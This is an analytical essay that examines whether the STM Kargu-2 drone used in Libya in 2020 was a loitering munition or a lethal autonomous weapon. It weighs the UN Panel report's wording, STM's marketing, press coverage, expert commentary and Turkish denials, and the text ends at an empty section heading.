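# Was the Kargu-2 drone in Libya a "loitering munition" or a "killer robot"?

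## The Kargu-2 and the two labels before 2021

The Kargu-2, built by the Ankara defence company STM, is a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives onto its target. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which reports to the Security Council on sanctions breaches, called the drone a lethal autonomous weapons system and said it had been used in Libya in 2020. Press reports described this as the first attack by a killer robot, while STM and many specialists call the drone a loitering munition.

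The two labels describe different properties. A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that waits over an area until a target appears, then dives into it and explodes. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) defines the class similarly, by its airframe, its sensors and its one-way ending. Under this definition, either a person or the machine could pick the target. A lethal autonomous weapons system, or LAWS, can select and engage targets without a human intervening in those steps, meaning that it chooses what or whom to attack and then applies force. "Killer robot" is the name campaigners and headline writers use for the same thing. This label depends only on who or what chooses the target, so it could also apply to a ship or a gun turret.

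### The drone

STM first showed the Kargu 2 in 2017, and Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017* (2017) gave it a range of 5 km and an endurance of ten minutes. The version that reached the Turkish army was more capable. STM's current product page, *KARGU*, lists a take-off weight of 7.7 kg with payload, an endurance of 30 minutes and a cruising speed of 20 metres per second. The control range is 6.5 km with the ground station's own antenna and 10 km with an external one. Some of these figures are newer than the fighting in Libya. The product text from November 2020, in sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020), gives a take-off weight of 7.06 kg and a range of 5 km, with the same endurance.

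The warhead is small, weighing 1.3 kg according to STM's brochure *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, from about August 2021. According to The War Zone's June 2020 article *Turkey Now Has Swarming Suicide Drones It Could Export*, buyers could choose a fragmentation charge for use against people in the open, a thermobaric charge (which kills by heat and blast) for buildings and caves, or a shaped charge for light armour. If set to burst in the air, the fragmentation charge could hit a group of people within a circle about six metres across.

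One soldier can carry and fly the system. The drone has a daylight and infrared camera with tenfold optical zoom. A radio data link carries video to a portable ground control unit with a touchscreen, and commands back to the drone. The operator can break off an attack in flight. The 2020 text also lists an emergency self-destruct, and the current page lists a return-home function that makes an unused drone available again.

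C4Defence's *Loitering Munition to Turkish Armed Forces* (2020) reported that Turkey had that January received the first deliveries from an order for 356 of the drones. It described the Kargu-2 as more autonomous than its predecessor but did not explain how, and nearly everything written about the drone before 2021 has the same omission.

### What "autonomous" can mean in a small drone

The word can refer to at least four abilities, and each adds something to the one before.

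The Kargu's simplest automatic function is flying a route. The operator sets waypoints, and the autopilot follows them by satellite navigation and holds the drone steady at the end. This function alone is enough for an attack. As The War Zone described, the operator could give the Kargu a fixed position and have it fly there and explode, like an ordinary missile. The flight is automatic, but a person has chosen the spot. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a paper from Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, draws the important distinction between weapons of this kind, where a human sets the place and moment of force, and weapons that apply force in response to what their sensors detect.

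Terminal guidance comes next. The operator sees a target on the screen, such as a pick-up truck, and marks it. Software then follows that patch of the image from one video frame to the next and corrects the dive until impact, even if the truck drives off. The software does the steering, which is hard to do by hand at around 150 km/h over a radio link, but the operator chooses what to hit.

A third ability is recognising classes of object. A program trained on many labelled pictures classifies objects in the camera image as "vehicle" or "person", usually with a score for how good the match is. On a drone with an operator, the result may be just a box drawn around a shape on the screen. The operator can accept the suggestion, ignore it, or notice a mistake, such as a farmer identified as a soldier.

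The drone chooses a target itself only when it has the fourth ability. The operator sends it to an area, and it attacks something there that matches its stored target description. The camera and recognition program can be the same as before, but a match now starts the attack instead of prompting a person. The fourth ability is therefore easy to add once the third exists, though not easy to add well, and it is very hard to detect from outside.

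A broken data link affects these abilities differently. The drone can still fly its route, because the autopilot is on board, and strike coordinates already entered. It can also complete terminal guidance if the operator marked the target before the link failed and the tracking runs on the drone, as STM's word "embedded" implies. Recognition keeps running, but the operator can no longer see its results or the camera picture, mark a new target or call off the attack. A drone that loses its link before anyone has marked a target can therefore attack only a stored position, unless it has the fourth ability.

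The link between the drone and its operator matters so much in the dispute because the UN panel's case rested on attacks that needed no such connection. STM's product texts of 2018 and 2020 list the abort and self-destruct functions but include no rule for what the drone does when it loses contact.

### What STM advertised, and what it showed

In its June 2018 product text, reproduced in MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018), STM advertised the Kargu with "both autonomous and manual modes". The company promised a rapid response, through image processing and machine learning, against targets "(i.e. vehicle, person etc.)", and listed "joint autonomous tracking, steering & hit" among the features. The following month, STM announced a successful strike test at Kırıkkale, east of Ankara. Shephard Media's *STM's Kargu passes precision strike test* reported the company's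 statement that the drone could recognise and strike targets in complex and crowded areas.

STM's text of November 2020 kept the two modes and the phrase "autonomous and precise hit", and referred to "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform". But it no longer mentioned vehicles and persons, and "autonomous dispatch and operation algorithms" had become algorithms for navigation and control. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, a companion to their report, trace STM's change of language to the UN report. The November text suggests that STM had already softened its wording to a lesser degree before then. This is weak evidence, since a copywriter may simply have trimmed a clumsy sentence, and the older wording remained in circulation. Rešlová, in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the law of war,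 reprints a June 2021 article in which the technology site The Verge still quotes it.

The brochures describe fewer of the four abilities than their tone suggests. Both list "Tracking, steering & hit", which describes terminal guidance, and "Object tracking, detection and classification", which adds recognition. Neither states that the drone chooses which of the classified objects to attack. Neither defines "autonomous mode" either, so a buyer could take the phrase to mean anything from following waypoints to finding and attacking targets without an operator.

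Before the UN report, The War Zone gave the clearest description of the fourth ability. Besides manual control and the strike on a fixed position, its article described a third mode, in which the operator directs the Kargu to an area where it detects and engages targets on its own. The article called this "semi-autonomous" because the operator could redirect the drone or abort as long as the link to it held. Without that link, the description would come very close to that of a lethal autonomous weapons system. The article reports no test or use of this mode.

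Murat İkinci, then the head of STM, claimed more for the drones than the company's brochures did. In September 2019 he told the newspaper *Hürriyet* that all the drones in a squadron had artificial intelligence and facial recognition, and that if one failed or came under attack, the others could take over its mission, according to Daily Sabah's *Domestically-developed kamikaze drones to join Turkish army's inventory as of 2020* (2019). Facial recognition matches a face to a stored picture of a particular person, which is a different ability from telling a person from a truck. If it worked from the air, the drone could search for a specific individual.

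There are reasons to doubt that report. It says İkinci gave the drone's weight as under 70 kg, about ten times STM's figure, and its range as 15 km. It also says that 30 of the drones could destroy an entire brigade and a warship, which seems unlikely with warheads of 1.3 kg each. STM's product texts of 2018 and 2020 do not mention faces, and Watts and Bode say only that STM was "reportedly developing" facial recognition software. Even so, by November Biometric Update's *Turkey adds autonomous facial recognition kamikaze drones to military portfolio* had repeated the remark from Daily Sabah, describing facial recognition as a feature of drones about to enter service.

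The swarm plans followed a similar course, but in this case STM's own later statements show how far the work had progressed. In a September 2019 text printed in Al Defaiya's *STM Introduces Mini-UAV Systems at DSEI 2019* (2019), the company said that the Kargu could already fly missions with more than 20 drones "without user interaction". Nine months later, STM's *AA Tours State of the Art Turkish UAV Maker* (2020) gave the number as up to 20, reported that engineers were still improving the swarm algorithms, and put "full swarming abilities" 12 to 18 months away. Those abilities depended on KERKES, a project meant to let drones work in any environment, which STM's 2021 brochure describes as including places without satellite navigation or radio contact. STM's *Swarm UAVs Score Direct Hits in Live Ammunition Test* (2026) dates the first live-ammunition test of a 20-drone Kargu swarm to January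 2026. In March 2020, the month of the Libyan offensive that the UN panel described, STM was therefore still developing both the swarm and the technology meant to let the drone operate without a radio link.

STM's promotional videos are better evidence of what the Kargu-2 could do than its marketing language, though STM edited the videos too. Watts and Bode describe one from April 2018 that presents the drone as "fire-and-forget", meaning that the operator need do nothing after launch. Someone enters the target's coordinates, the drone flies there, and its detection software identifies a stationary pick-up truck and attacks it. This goes beyond terminal guidance because the software finds the truck in the image, but it is some way short of an unrestricted search because a person has already specified the target's location. As they describe it, the video does not show what the drone would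 have done if there had been two trucks, or a truck and a bus. In a video from August 2020, an operator reportedly selects the target and switches on the attack mode, and the drone carries out only the dive. That video's title already called the Kargu a "loitering munition system", so STM did not invent the term to defend itself against the UN report.

Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence for only two of the 24 loitering munitions in their catalogue, Russia's Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2. They worked from brochures, press reports and other open material, and they warn that a weapon may have a feature that no army uses. Other makers besides STM also advertise ambiguously. According to a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2023), most makers of loitering munitions say a human operator controls the use of force, while some also hint that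 their product could attack without one. The post uses the Kargu-2 as its example.

### A weapon that carries both labels

One weapon could already fit both labels in the 1980s, when Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy to destroy air-defence radars. Before launch, the crew programs an area and a set of radio frequencies. The Harpy launches from a canister on a truck, flies to the area and circles for up to nine hours while its seeker searches for those frequencies. When it detects a matching signal, it homes in on the source and explodes. If the radar crew switches the radar off in time, the Harpy breaks off its dive and goes back to circling. Nobody on the launching side chooses or knows beforehand which emitter it will hit. The Harpy is plainly a loitering munition, and its manufacturer advertises it as a "Fire and Forget autonomous weapon".

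The same company's Harop shows that a loitering munition need not be a killer robot. It too flies to a holding area and waits, but it has a camera and a two-way data link, and an operator picks the target from the video and authorises the attack. Watts and Bode list Turkey as a user of both the Harpy and the Harop. Most loitering munitions now on the market resemble the Harop, at least in their advertising, and Bode and Watts conclude that these do not fit neatly into the category of autonomous weapons. They also caution that it is unclear whether any army has fielded the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

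The Harpy is an imperfect comparison for the Kargu-2. The Harpy can identify a radar by its signal, and few other things on a battlefield emit a matching one. Identifying people by camera depends on their appearance, and the people in view may be soldiers, civilians, or soldiers trying to surrender. Still, the comparison shows that calling the Kargu-2 a loitering munition does not refute the charge that it is an autonomous weapon. Whether it is one depends on the fourth ability.

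In 2020, states had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapons system. They discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose Group of Governmental Experts works by consensus. Specialists did not use the term consistently either. In the Verge article that Rešlová reprints, Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, says that some people call loitering munitions lethal autonomous weapons and others do not. He attributes this to the line between "automated" and "autonomous", which has moved over the decades.

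Researchers and campaigners meanwhile used their own categories. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) surveyed loitering weapons alongside air-defence guns, robotic sentries and the systems that shield tanks from incoming missiles. *Slippery Slope* (2021), a report first published in November 2019 by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, named the Kargu among the loitering munitions that "risk crossing the line into lethal autonomous weapons". PAX was one of the drone's more watchful critics, but four months before the fighting that made the Kargu famous, it still judged that the drone had not crossed that line.

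## What the UN report of March 2021 says

### The war and the Panel's task

In April 2019 armed groups loyal to Khalifa Haftar, the commander who dominated eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-backed Government of National Accord. By the end of that year neither side was gaining ground, and Haftar had stronger air power, with fighter jets, attack helicopters and Wing Loong II armed drones. Turkey changed the balance by signing a military agreement with the Tripoli government on 27 November 2019 and sending frigates, air-defence systems, advisers and drones. On 27 March 2020 the prime minister, Faiez Serraj, announced Operation Peace Storm, an offensive along the coast. His forces retook the western coast in April and pushed Haftar's troops away from Tripoli by early June. The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 23 October.

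The UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) is 548 pages long and covers the Kargu-2 only briefly. The Panel's job was to find breaches of the sanctions, above all of the arms embargo that the Security Council imposed in 2011. The embargo covers arms and related materiel of all types, so a Kargu-2 would have breached it whether a soldier steered the drone onto every target or the drone chose targets itself. The Panel also counted as breaches a diving course for government troops and every landing by a Turkish military cargo plane, whatever the plane carried. According to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026), the Panel's latest report, on the period from October 2024 to February 2026, again names Türkiye among the states in breach.

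Six independent experts signed the report, which was not a ruling by the United Nations. They sent it to the Security Council's sanctions committee, which considered it on 5 March 2021. The UN declined to comment when the passage about the drone became news, according to the press article *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*.

### One drone under two names

The passage comes in a short part of the report on how the embargo breaches had changed the war. Paragraph 63 lists the Turkish equipment behind the offensive, including howitzers, rocket launchers and Bayraktar TB2 armed drones. It then says that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by crewless combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2 ... and other ...". Paragraph 64 repeats the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" without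 naming a model, and neither paragraph defines it.

Elsewhere in the same report, the Panel listed an "STM Kargu-2 loitering munition" among the illegal transfers to the Tripoli government's forces, with Turkey as the state responsible. The title of annex 30, the one-page infographic on the drone, also uses the term "loitering munition". The Panel thus used that term when recording a breach, and "lethal autonomous weapons system" when describing the drone's effect on the fighting. A weapon can be both, as the Harpy shows, but the Panel did not explain why it changed terms.

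The phrase in paragraph 63 is also ambiguous. "Such as" may apply to everything that follows, in which case the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions are all examples of lethal autonomous weapons systems. Or it may apply only to the Kargu-2, and the sentence then lists crewless combat aircraft, lethal autonomous weapons systems, and other loitering munitions as three kinds of weapon.

On either reading, "other" implies that the Kargu-2 is a loitering munition, and "such as" implies that it is a lethal autonomous weapons system. The readings differ in how much the second label tells the reader. If the Panel regarded loitering munitions in general as autonomous weapons, the label would have applied to the Kargu-2 even with an operator choosing each target. If the Panel kept other loitering munitions apart, it must have thought that the Kargu-2 had something they lacked, presumably the ability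 to attack without an operator. Only that narrower use of the label would be evidence about the Kargu-2 in particular.

The Russian translation of the report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya resolves the ambiguity in this sentence. Its case endings attach "other loitering munitions" to the verb "attacked" and not to "such as", which makes them a separate item rather than another example. The Spanish and French translations keep the ambiguity. Because the original is in English, the Russian text is evidence of how one translator understood the experts' sentence, but only weak evidence of what they meant.

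The Panel's own lists suggest what some of the "other" munitions were. They include an Israeli-made Harpy, dated 6 April 2020, and a WB Warmate, dated 14 April. The Panel listed the Harpy among transfers to the Tripoli government's side but named no state as responsible, and it had not identified the Warmate's supplier or user. The Harpy seriously complicates the reading of paragraph 63, because it attacks radars without an operator, which is very nearly what the paragraph describes. The experts may have been thinking partly of the Harpy when they wrote about autonomous weapons in the plural. But the Kargu-2 is the only model they named there, so a reader has to assume that the description covers it.

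### What "programmed to attack" means

In the sentence that made the report famous, the Panel wrote that these autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, which gave them "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The Panel's words describe how someone had set the weapons up, but do not show whether a person or the machine chose the targets. A drone without a data link can still strike stored coordinates or complete its terminal guidance onto a target that a person has marked. Both possibilities fit the Panel's words as well as a search in which the machine selects the target.

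The report's best support for the idea that the Kargu-2 searches for its own targets is the word "find" in the phrase "fire, forget and find". Many "fire and forget" missiles fly at a target that a person has already picked. By adding "find", the Panel probably meant that the weapon looks for its target after launch. But the word would also fit STM's 2018 video, in which the software located a truck only at coordinates that someone had entered. The phrase therefore does not settle the question at issue, which is whether the weapon can find any truck within several kilometres or only a truck at a given spot.

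A weapon described as not "requiring" a data link may still have one. An operator could have watched the video throughout and kept the power to break off the attack, with the programming as a fallback in case the signal dropped. Haftar's opponents had a reason to want such a fallback, because the Panel lists a commercial anti-drone gun, identified on 20 March 2020, among the equipment transferred to his forces. Guns of this type typically jam the radio signals that a small drone depends on. The risk of jamming makes such a setting plausible, but the setting would also help a drone that only completes a dive onto a marked target.

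Finally, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote of a "capability" but did not write that any drone had used it. The Spanish translation keeps "capability", but the French and Russian translations lose the distinction. In the French, the weapons "were" really in an automatic homing mode, and the Russian refers to the full use of an autonomous guidance mode. These two official UN texts therefore come closer than the original to reporting an autonomous attack.

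### Who attacked, and who suffered the "casualties"

The report says that targets were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by crewless combat aircraft or lethal autonomous weapons systems, so the phrase doesn't describe the Kargu-2 alone, though it can sound as if it does. The combat aircraft included the Bayraktar TB2, a much larger drone that fires missiles and that a crew flies from the ground. The sentence would be true if TB2s had carried out nearly all of the attacks and a few Kargu-2s the rest. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* quoted it with an ellipsis in place of the combat aircraft, which leaves the autonomous weapons as the only attackers.

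The word "remotely" does not help much either. It could mean that an operator controlled the drone from a distance, which would count against autonomy, but it more likely means only that the attackers were not present on the ground.

Paragraphs 63 and 64 summarize how the campaign went and do not record any particular strike by a Kargu-2. They give no date, place, unit, target or number of dead for such a strike. When the Panel investigated a specific incident, it could be far more exact, including about what it did not know. On the air strike of 4 January 2020 against the Tripoli military academy, it gave the number of dead, considered whether the cadets were lawful targets, and annexed a technical report from the Tripoli authorities that identified the missile from its fragments. On the attacks that killed 17 civilians at Qasr Bin Ghashir on 3 June, it wrote that its images were too coarse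 to show what type of explosive weapon had hit the area.

The only mention of losses is in paragraph 64. The Panel wrote that combat drones and lethal autonomous weapons systems continually harassed Haftar's retreating units, and that together they were highly effective against the Pantsir S-1, a truck-mounted air-defence system supplied by the United Arab Emirates. The next sentence begins, "These suffered significant casualties, even when used in a passive electro-optical role". "These" refers to the Pantsirs. A passive electro-optical role means tracking aircraft by camera with the radar switched off, which applies to an air-defence system and not to soldiers, and the following sentence discusses the removal of the Pantsir threat.

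The report's use of "casualties" for vehicles, which is odd but common among soldiers, misled careful readers. The article from The Verge that Rešlová reprints says that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result of the harassment. The UN's French translator made the same mistake, writing that these forces had lost a large number of fighters. In the Spanish text, the missiles suffer the losses, and in the Russian, the systems suffer serious damage. People may well have died in those vehicles, but the Panel did not count them or say which weapon had destroyed which Pantsir. Some Pantsirs were lost while in passive mode, which suggests that the Harpy did not cause all of the losses, since it has no signal to follow when a Pantsir's radar is off. A weapon with a camera must have found those Pantsirs, and both the TB2 and the Kargu-2 have one.

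### The evidence behind the passage

The Panel attached a single source note to the heading of this part of the report, covering all six paragraphs. The note lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, a policy brief from the PRIO Cyprus Centre, the Panel's own continuing analysis, an article from the Middle East Institute on how Turkey won the war for Tripoli, and commentary on social media. Any of these could be the origin of the statement about programming. The statement would be good evidence if it came from a confidential source who had prepared the drones for launch, but almost worthless as evidence if it came from a commentator who had read STM's brochure, since the company was already advertising an autonomous mode that it had not defined.

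The sentence about programming has no note of its own, although the Panel cited a confidential source for the next sentence, which says that a Turkish electronic warfare system called Koral had jammed Haftar's drones. The experts may have thought the general note was enough for the Kargu-2, or they may not have seen the sentence as contentious. It was a passing technical remark in a report about embargo breaches. Without a specific note, nobody outside the Panel can tell whether the most quoted sentence in the report is based on testimony, documents or inference.

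The experts wrote that they had kept to the highest achievable standard of proof and relied on corroborated evidence, but the pandemic restricted their travel, and the visit to Libya they mention took place in late November 2020, after the ceasefire. Turkey, the one government likely to know how the drones had been set up, either did not answer their questions about arms supplies or answered without detail. The French defence site Theatrum Belli argued in *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* that it was hard to see how anyone without equipment to intercept the drones' radio traffic could assert that they had flown fully autonomously. This is a fair objection to evidence from videos and wreckage, which can identify a drone's model but will rarely show what mode it was in. It is weaker if the evidence came from an operator or adviser, who would know the settings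 without intercepting anything.

The evidence that the drone reached Libya is stronger, because establishing such facts was the Panel's job. The Panel described the infographics in its annexes as giving the details and evidence of the major breaches, and annex 30 does this for the Kargu-2. The list of transfers includes the Kargu-2 without a caveat. For the Anka, a larger Turkish drone, the Panel stated a confidence level of more than 80 per cent, based on pictures of wreckage, and wrote in paragraph 63 that the Anka had "probably" supplied intelligence. It did not use "probably" for the Kargu-2 or for the statement about programming. The experts evidently believed both claims, but their confidence does not replace a source.

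The list gives 27 May 2020 as the date the Panel identified the transfer of the Kargu-2. The drones may have arrived or first been used on a different day. 27 May was two months after Serraj announced the offensive and about a week before Haftar's forces left the outskirts of Tripoli. Accounts that place the attack in March 2020 use the date of Serraj's announcement, given at the start of paragraph 63, for the pursuit of the convoys, which the Panel said only happened "subsequently".

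## How the press, analysts, campaigners and STM described the drone from 2021 on

### From "may have" to "did"

The UN Panel's report came out in March 2021, but its remarks on the Kargu-2 became news only in late May. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an analysis from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), names David Hambling and Zachary Kallenborn as the first to report them. Hambling wrote in New Scientist, and Kallenborn, who studied drone warfare at the University of Maryland, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Kallenborn's headline is reproduced in RobotShop Community's forum post *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya?*, and his headline's answer to that question was "Quite possibly". The summary below it presented the drone's autonomous mode as a fact and its use against retreating soldiers as a possibility.

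Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* kept the doubt in its headline, but opened by stating flatly that a drone that "can select and engage targets on its own" had attacked soldiers in Libya, with "if confirmed" following in the next line. Most readers will take this to mean that the drone chose its own targets, though the sentence could be true even if an operator had picked every one, because it states the drone's ability and the attack separately. Axios also shortened the Panel's "hunted down and remotely engaged" to "hunted down and ... engaged", dropping the one word that might suggest a distant operator. It also cited the UN report as saying that the Kargu selects targets by computer vision, which the passage it quoted does not mention.

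NPR's headline of 1 June, carried by Connecticut Public (2021), has the same construction, "*A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* Was Used In Combat ...". The article is more careful. It says the new development, "if confirmed", was that the drone "had the capacity to operate autonomously", and that the incident "may or may not" have been the first battlefield killing by an autonomous drone. Two days later the New York Times published *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*. The headline rightly left open whether a human was in control, but the newspaper still assumed that a particular drone had attacked soldiers in a particular battle, although the Panel had described no individual strike.

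Other outlets reported the possible attack as fact. CNET did so in its headline, preserved in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*, and its quotation from the Panel left out the combat aircraft, as Stop Killer Robots' did. Business Insider wrote, in a headline reproduced by The EurAsian Times, that a "rogue killer drone" had hunted down "a human target without being instructed to". "Rogue" suggests a machine that disobeys its operators, but the Panel wrote that the weapons had been programmed to attack.

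Writers also sometimes dropped the doubt when they quoted one another. World Politics Review's *The Campaign to Ban ‘Killer Robots’ Just Got a Boost* cited the Axios headline without its "may", though it granted that the coverage might seem overblown because the Panel's subject was arms supplies. The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* said the UN report stated that the drones were in "autonomous mode", a phrase absent from the Panel's account of the fighting. George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* began with a drone "that autonomously attacked soldiers" and then quoted Kallenborn, the university's own expert, as saying, "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people".

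Reason's *Autonomous 'Slaughterbot' Drones Reportedly Attack Libyans Using Facial Recognition Tech* included facial recognition in its description of the attack, although the Panel's account of the fighting does not mention it. The magazine took this doubtful sales claim from former STM chief Murat İkinci's 2019 remarks to *Hürriyet*, and also repeated his implausible figures for weight and range.

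### What the analysts inferred

Kallenborn and Jack McDonald of King's College London agreed on more than the coverage suggests. Kallenborn told the New York Times that the drone had clearly been in the conflict, but he did not know whether it had selected its own target or harmed anyone while acting autonomously: "The U.N. report heavily implies, but does not state, that it did." He was confident that the weapon could attack by itself but unsure whether an operator had decided to use that mode against people. He also doubted that anyone could tell by watching, because a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually", as he told The Verge in the article that Rešlová reprints.

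McDonald accepted that the platform was "open to being used in an autonomous way", but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also noted that the fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon. His reading is safer because the Panel wrote only of a "capability" and gave no specific source. Both men may have accepted the capability too readily, since the public evidence for it was largely STM's undefined "autonomous mode". James Vincent of The Verge, by contrast, asked whether a manufacturer's demo reel or brochure deserved trust.

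Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations did not see why the story had gained so much attention. Loitering munitions had already fought in several wars, she noted, and several manufacturers claimed that theirs could act autonomously. This is a good objection to the word "first", but a weaker answer to the worry behind the headlines. Kallenborn explained that worry by comparing sensors. A weapon that homes in on radar will ignore a child walking down the street, because the child isn't carrying a high-powered radar, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier.

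In UNIDIR's analysis, which Defense One (2021) also published, the label depended on what the software did. If the Kargu-2 could carry out every step of a strike and tell targets apart by details such as facial features, it would fall within most definitions of a lethal autonomous weapons system. If it only locked onto targets and tracked them by camera, it would be more like a heat-seeking missile, which UNIDIR does not regard as truly autonomous even when no human supervises it. The institute guessed that the drones fell between the two, calling them "probably not quite killer robots, but also not quite dumb weapons". It thought they could probably pick out moving objects, and perhaps tell people from cars, but could not set priorities, adapt their tactics or make legal judgements.

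The distinction between choosing and tracking is useful, and it matches the difference between terminal guidance and a drone that searches for its own target. UNIDIR's list of missing abilities is a less convincing test. A drone that dives at the first human shape it detects has still chosen its target, even without tactics or an understanding of the law, and its crudeness makes it more dangerous. UNIDIR also counted programming the drone as a form of human control, but that would apply to the Harpy and almost any other weapon with software. Its warning about verification is stronger. Even examining the inside of the drone might not reveal what it can do, so inspectors would struggle to enforce any rule that depends on the word "autonomy".

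Elke Schwarz, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told The Verge that the debate should focus on what these systems do and how they do it, rather than on definitions, which she called "slippery and political". For the Kargu-2, that would mean asking STM exactly which functions run without an operator. The company's brochures had not made this clear.

Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law at Exeter, argued in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the popular question of whether a robot had killed someone was of military interest, but that the lawfulness of the attack mattered more from a humanitarian point of view. He wrote that an army could largely avoid the problem of telling fighters from civilians by sending the drone only to areas where it expected no civilians. Retreating troops were a harder case, because some may be wounded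 or trying to surrender, and the law forbids attacking those who are. Software might recognise a dropped rifle as a surrender, but it could easily overlook a soldier who was unconscious or unable to put his weapon down. Using a drone known to be incapable of sparing such people could amount to an order to give no quarter. Nasu held that commanders remain accountable in every case, and he saw little use in a treaty banning these weapons.

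Nasu is right that the label does not settle whether an attack was legal, since an operator can also dive a drone onto a man with his hands up. But his hardest case depends on whether an operator was in control, which is disputed. An operator watching the video could see the raised hands and break off the attack, while a drone without a link would have to recognise them itself. Nasu assumed that the Kargu-2 can select human targets, and quoted STM's phrase about embedded machine learning. The failure he feared could have happened only if the drone had that ability and someone used it.

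### Killer robot, precursor or warning

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, made the boldest claims of those campaigning against autonomous weapons. Its co-founder Max Tegmark responded to the UN report by tweeting "Killer robot proliferation has begun", as Reason reported. On 16 June 2021 he, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two others published "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Exist; They Must Be Banned", an article listed in CHAI's *Stuart Russell Publishes Articles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021). That November, the Future of Life Institute's *Real-Life Technologies that Prove Autonomous Weapons are Already Here* described Libya as the first documented case of an autonomous weapon in a real military operation. It called the Kargu-2 "a Slaughterbot", after the institute's 2017 film about swarms of small assassin drones.

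As evidence, the institute said that someone had recovered one of the drones after the attack. An inspection had supposedly shown that the model could target autonomously, recognise faces, form swarms and keep working when an enemy jammed its satellite navigation and radio. This is hard to believe, because wreckage would rarely show so much and the list closely resembles the claims STM and İkinci had made in public. STM was also still developing the swarm during the fighting.

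Stop Killer Robots took two positions within a year, and the second was far more cautious in classifying the drone. In its first response, the campaign said that autonomous weapons "have been used in Libya" and that the technology "is here now". In a December 2021 research paper with PAX, it quoted the Panel's sentence about programming but listed the Kargu as a loitering munition whose ground station lets the user approve or abort an attack. It said the ten systems in the paper were "not necessarily" autonomous weapons, though many could be configured to work as such, and predicted continued small steps towards autonomy "rather than a watershed moment".

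PAX, by contrast, strengthened its description of the Kargu. In 2019 it rated STM a company of "high concern" because STM worked on relevant technology and had not meaningfully answered a survey about human control, but it said only that loitering munitions like the Kargu risked crossing the line into autonomous weapons. PAX's current *Killer Robots* page calls the use of the Kargu in Libya "an example of autonomous weapons", citing the Panel's ambiguous sentence about programming.

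Mary Wareham, arms advocacy director at Human Rights Watch, told the New York Times that loitering munitions were a sign of people losing control over decisions to kill, "potentially to an unacceptable point", and called for a treaty. She was describing a trend in a class of weapons, and the newspaper does not quote her calling the Kargu-2 a killer robot. In its general description of the subject, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* calls armed drones "precursors" of fully autonomous weapons.

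### What the Turkish replies deny

STM did not answer the New York Times, but its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, spoke to Nikkei Asia. According to The EurAsian Times, he said that an attack required "a manual operator pressing a button", that the operator could cancel it at any time before the strike, and that the drone used autonomous technology only for navigation and for "differentiating humans, animals, vehicles". He was denying that the drone was capable of attacking without an operator. "We are not there yet," he said of autonomous technology. He added that STM believed a human should "ethically" be in the loop, which is a statement of policy. Stop Killer Robots pointed out in its paper that such a belief does not make an autonomous attack technically impossible.

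İsmail Demir, then the head of Turkish defence procurement, instead based his denial on how soldiers use the drone. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he said that the Turkish armed forces had an unambiguous procedure for issuing the final order and engaged only targets they had identified with complete certainty. He came close to contradicting Güleryüz about the machine itself when he said, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field." TurDef's English is rough, so this could mean either that Turkey had the capability ready or that it was able to develop it.

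Demir's assurance also may not cover every drone used in the offensive, which the Panel attributed to the Tripoli government's forces, with Turkish equipment and support. If Libyan crews operated some of the drones, they were not necessarily acting on Turkish orders.

The most specific reply came from unnamed Turkish military sources in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'*. They confirmed that Kargu-2s had been used in Libya on multiple occasions, but said the drones flew autonomously only as far as the target area and operators on the ground then decided whether to strike. Their confirmation supports the Panel's finding that the drone was in Libya, since the transfer had breached the arms embargo and they had no obvious reason to invent it. They had good reason to deny an autonomous attack, so their claim that operators made the decision deserves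 less weight. Al-Monitor confused matters by presenting the disputed claim as a technical specification, describing the drone's autonomous mode in almost the same words as the Panel's sentence about programming.

Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* shows how easily two different denials can be confused. According to its headline, STM denied having the capability, but its first sentence reports that STM denied the drone's use in autonomous attacks in Libya. A company could sell a drone capable of autonomous strikes and still truthfully deny that it was used for them in Libya.

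### STM's marketing after the report

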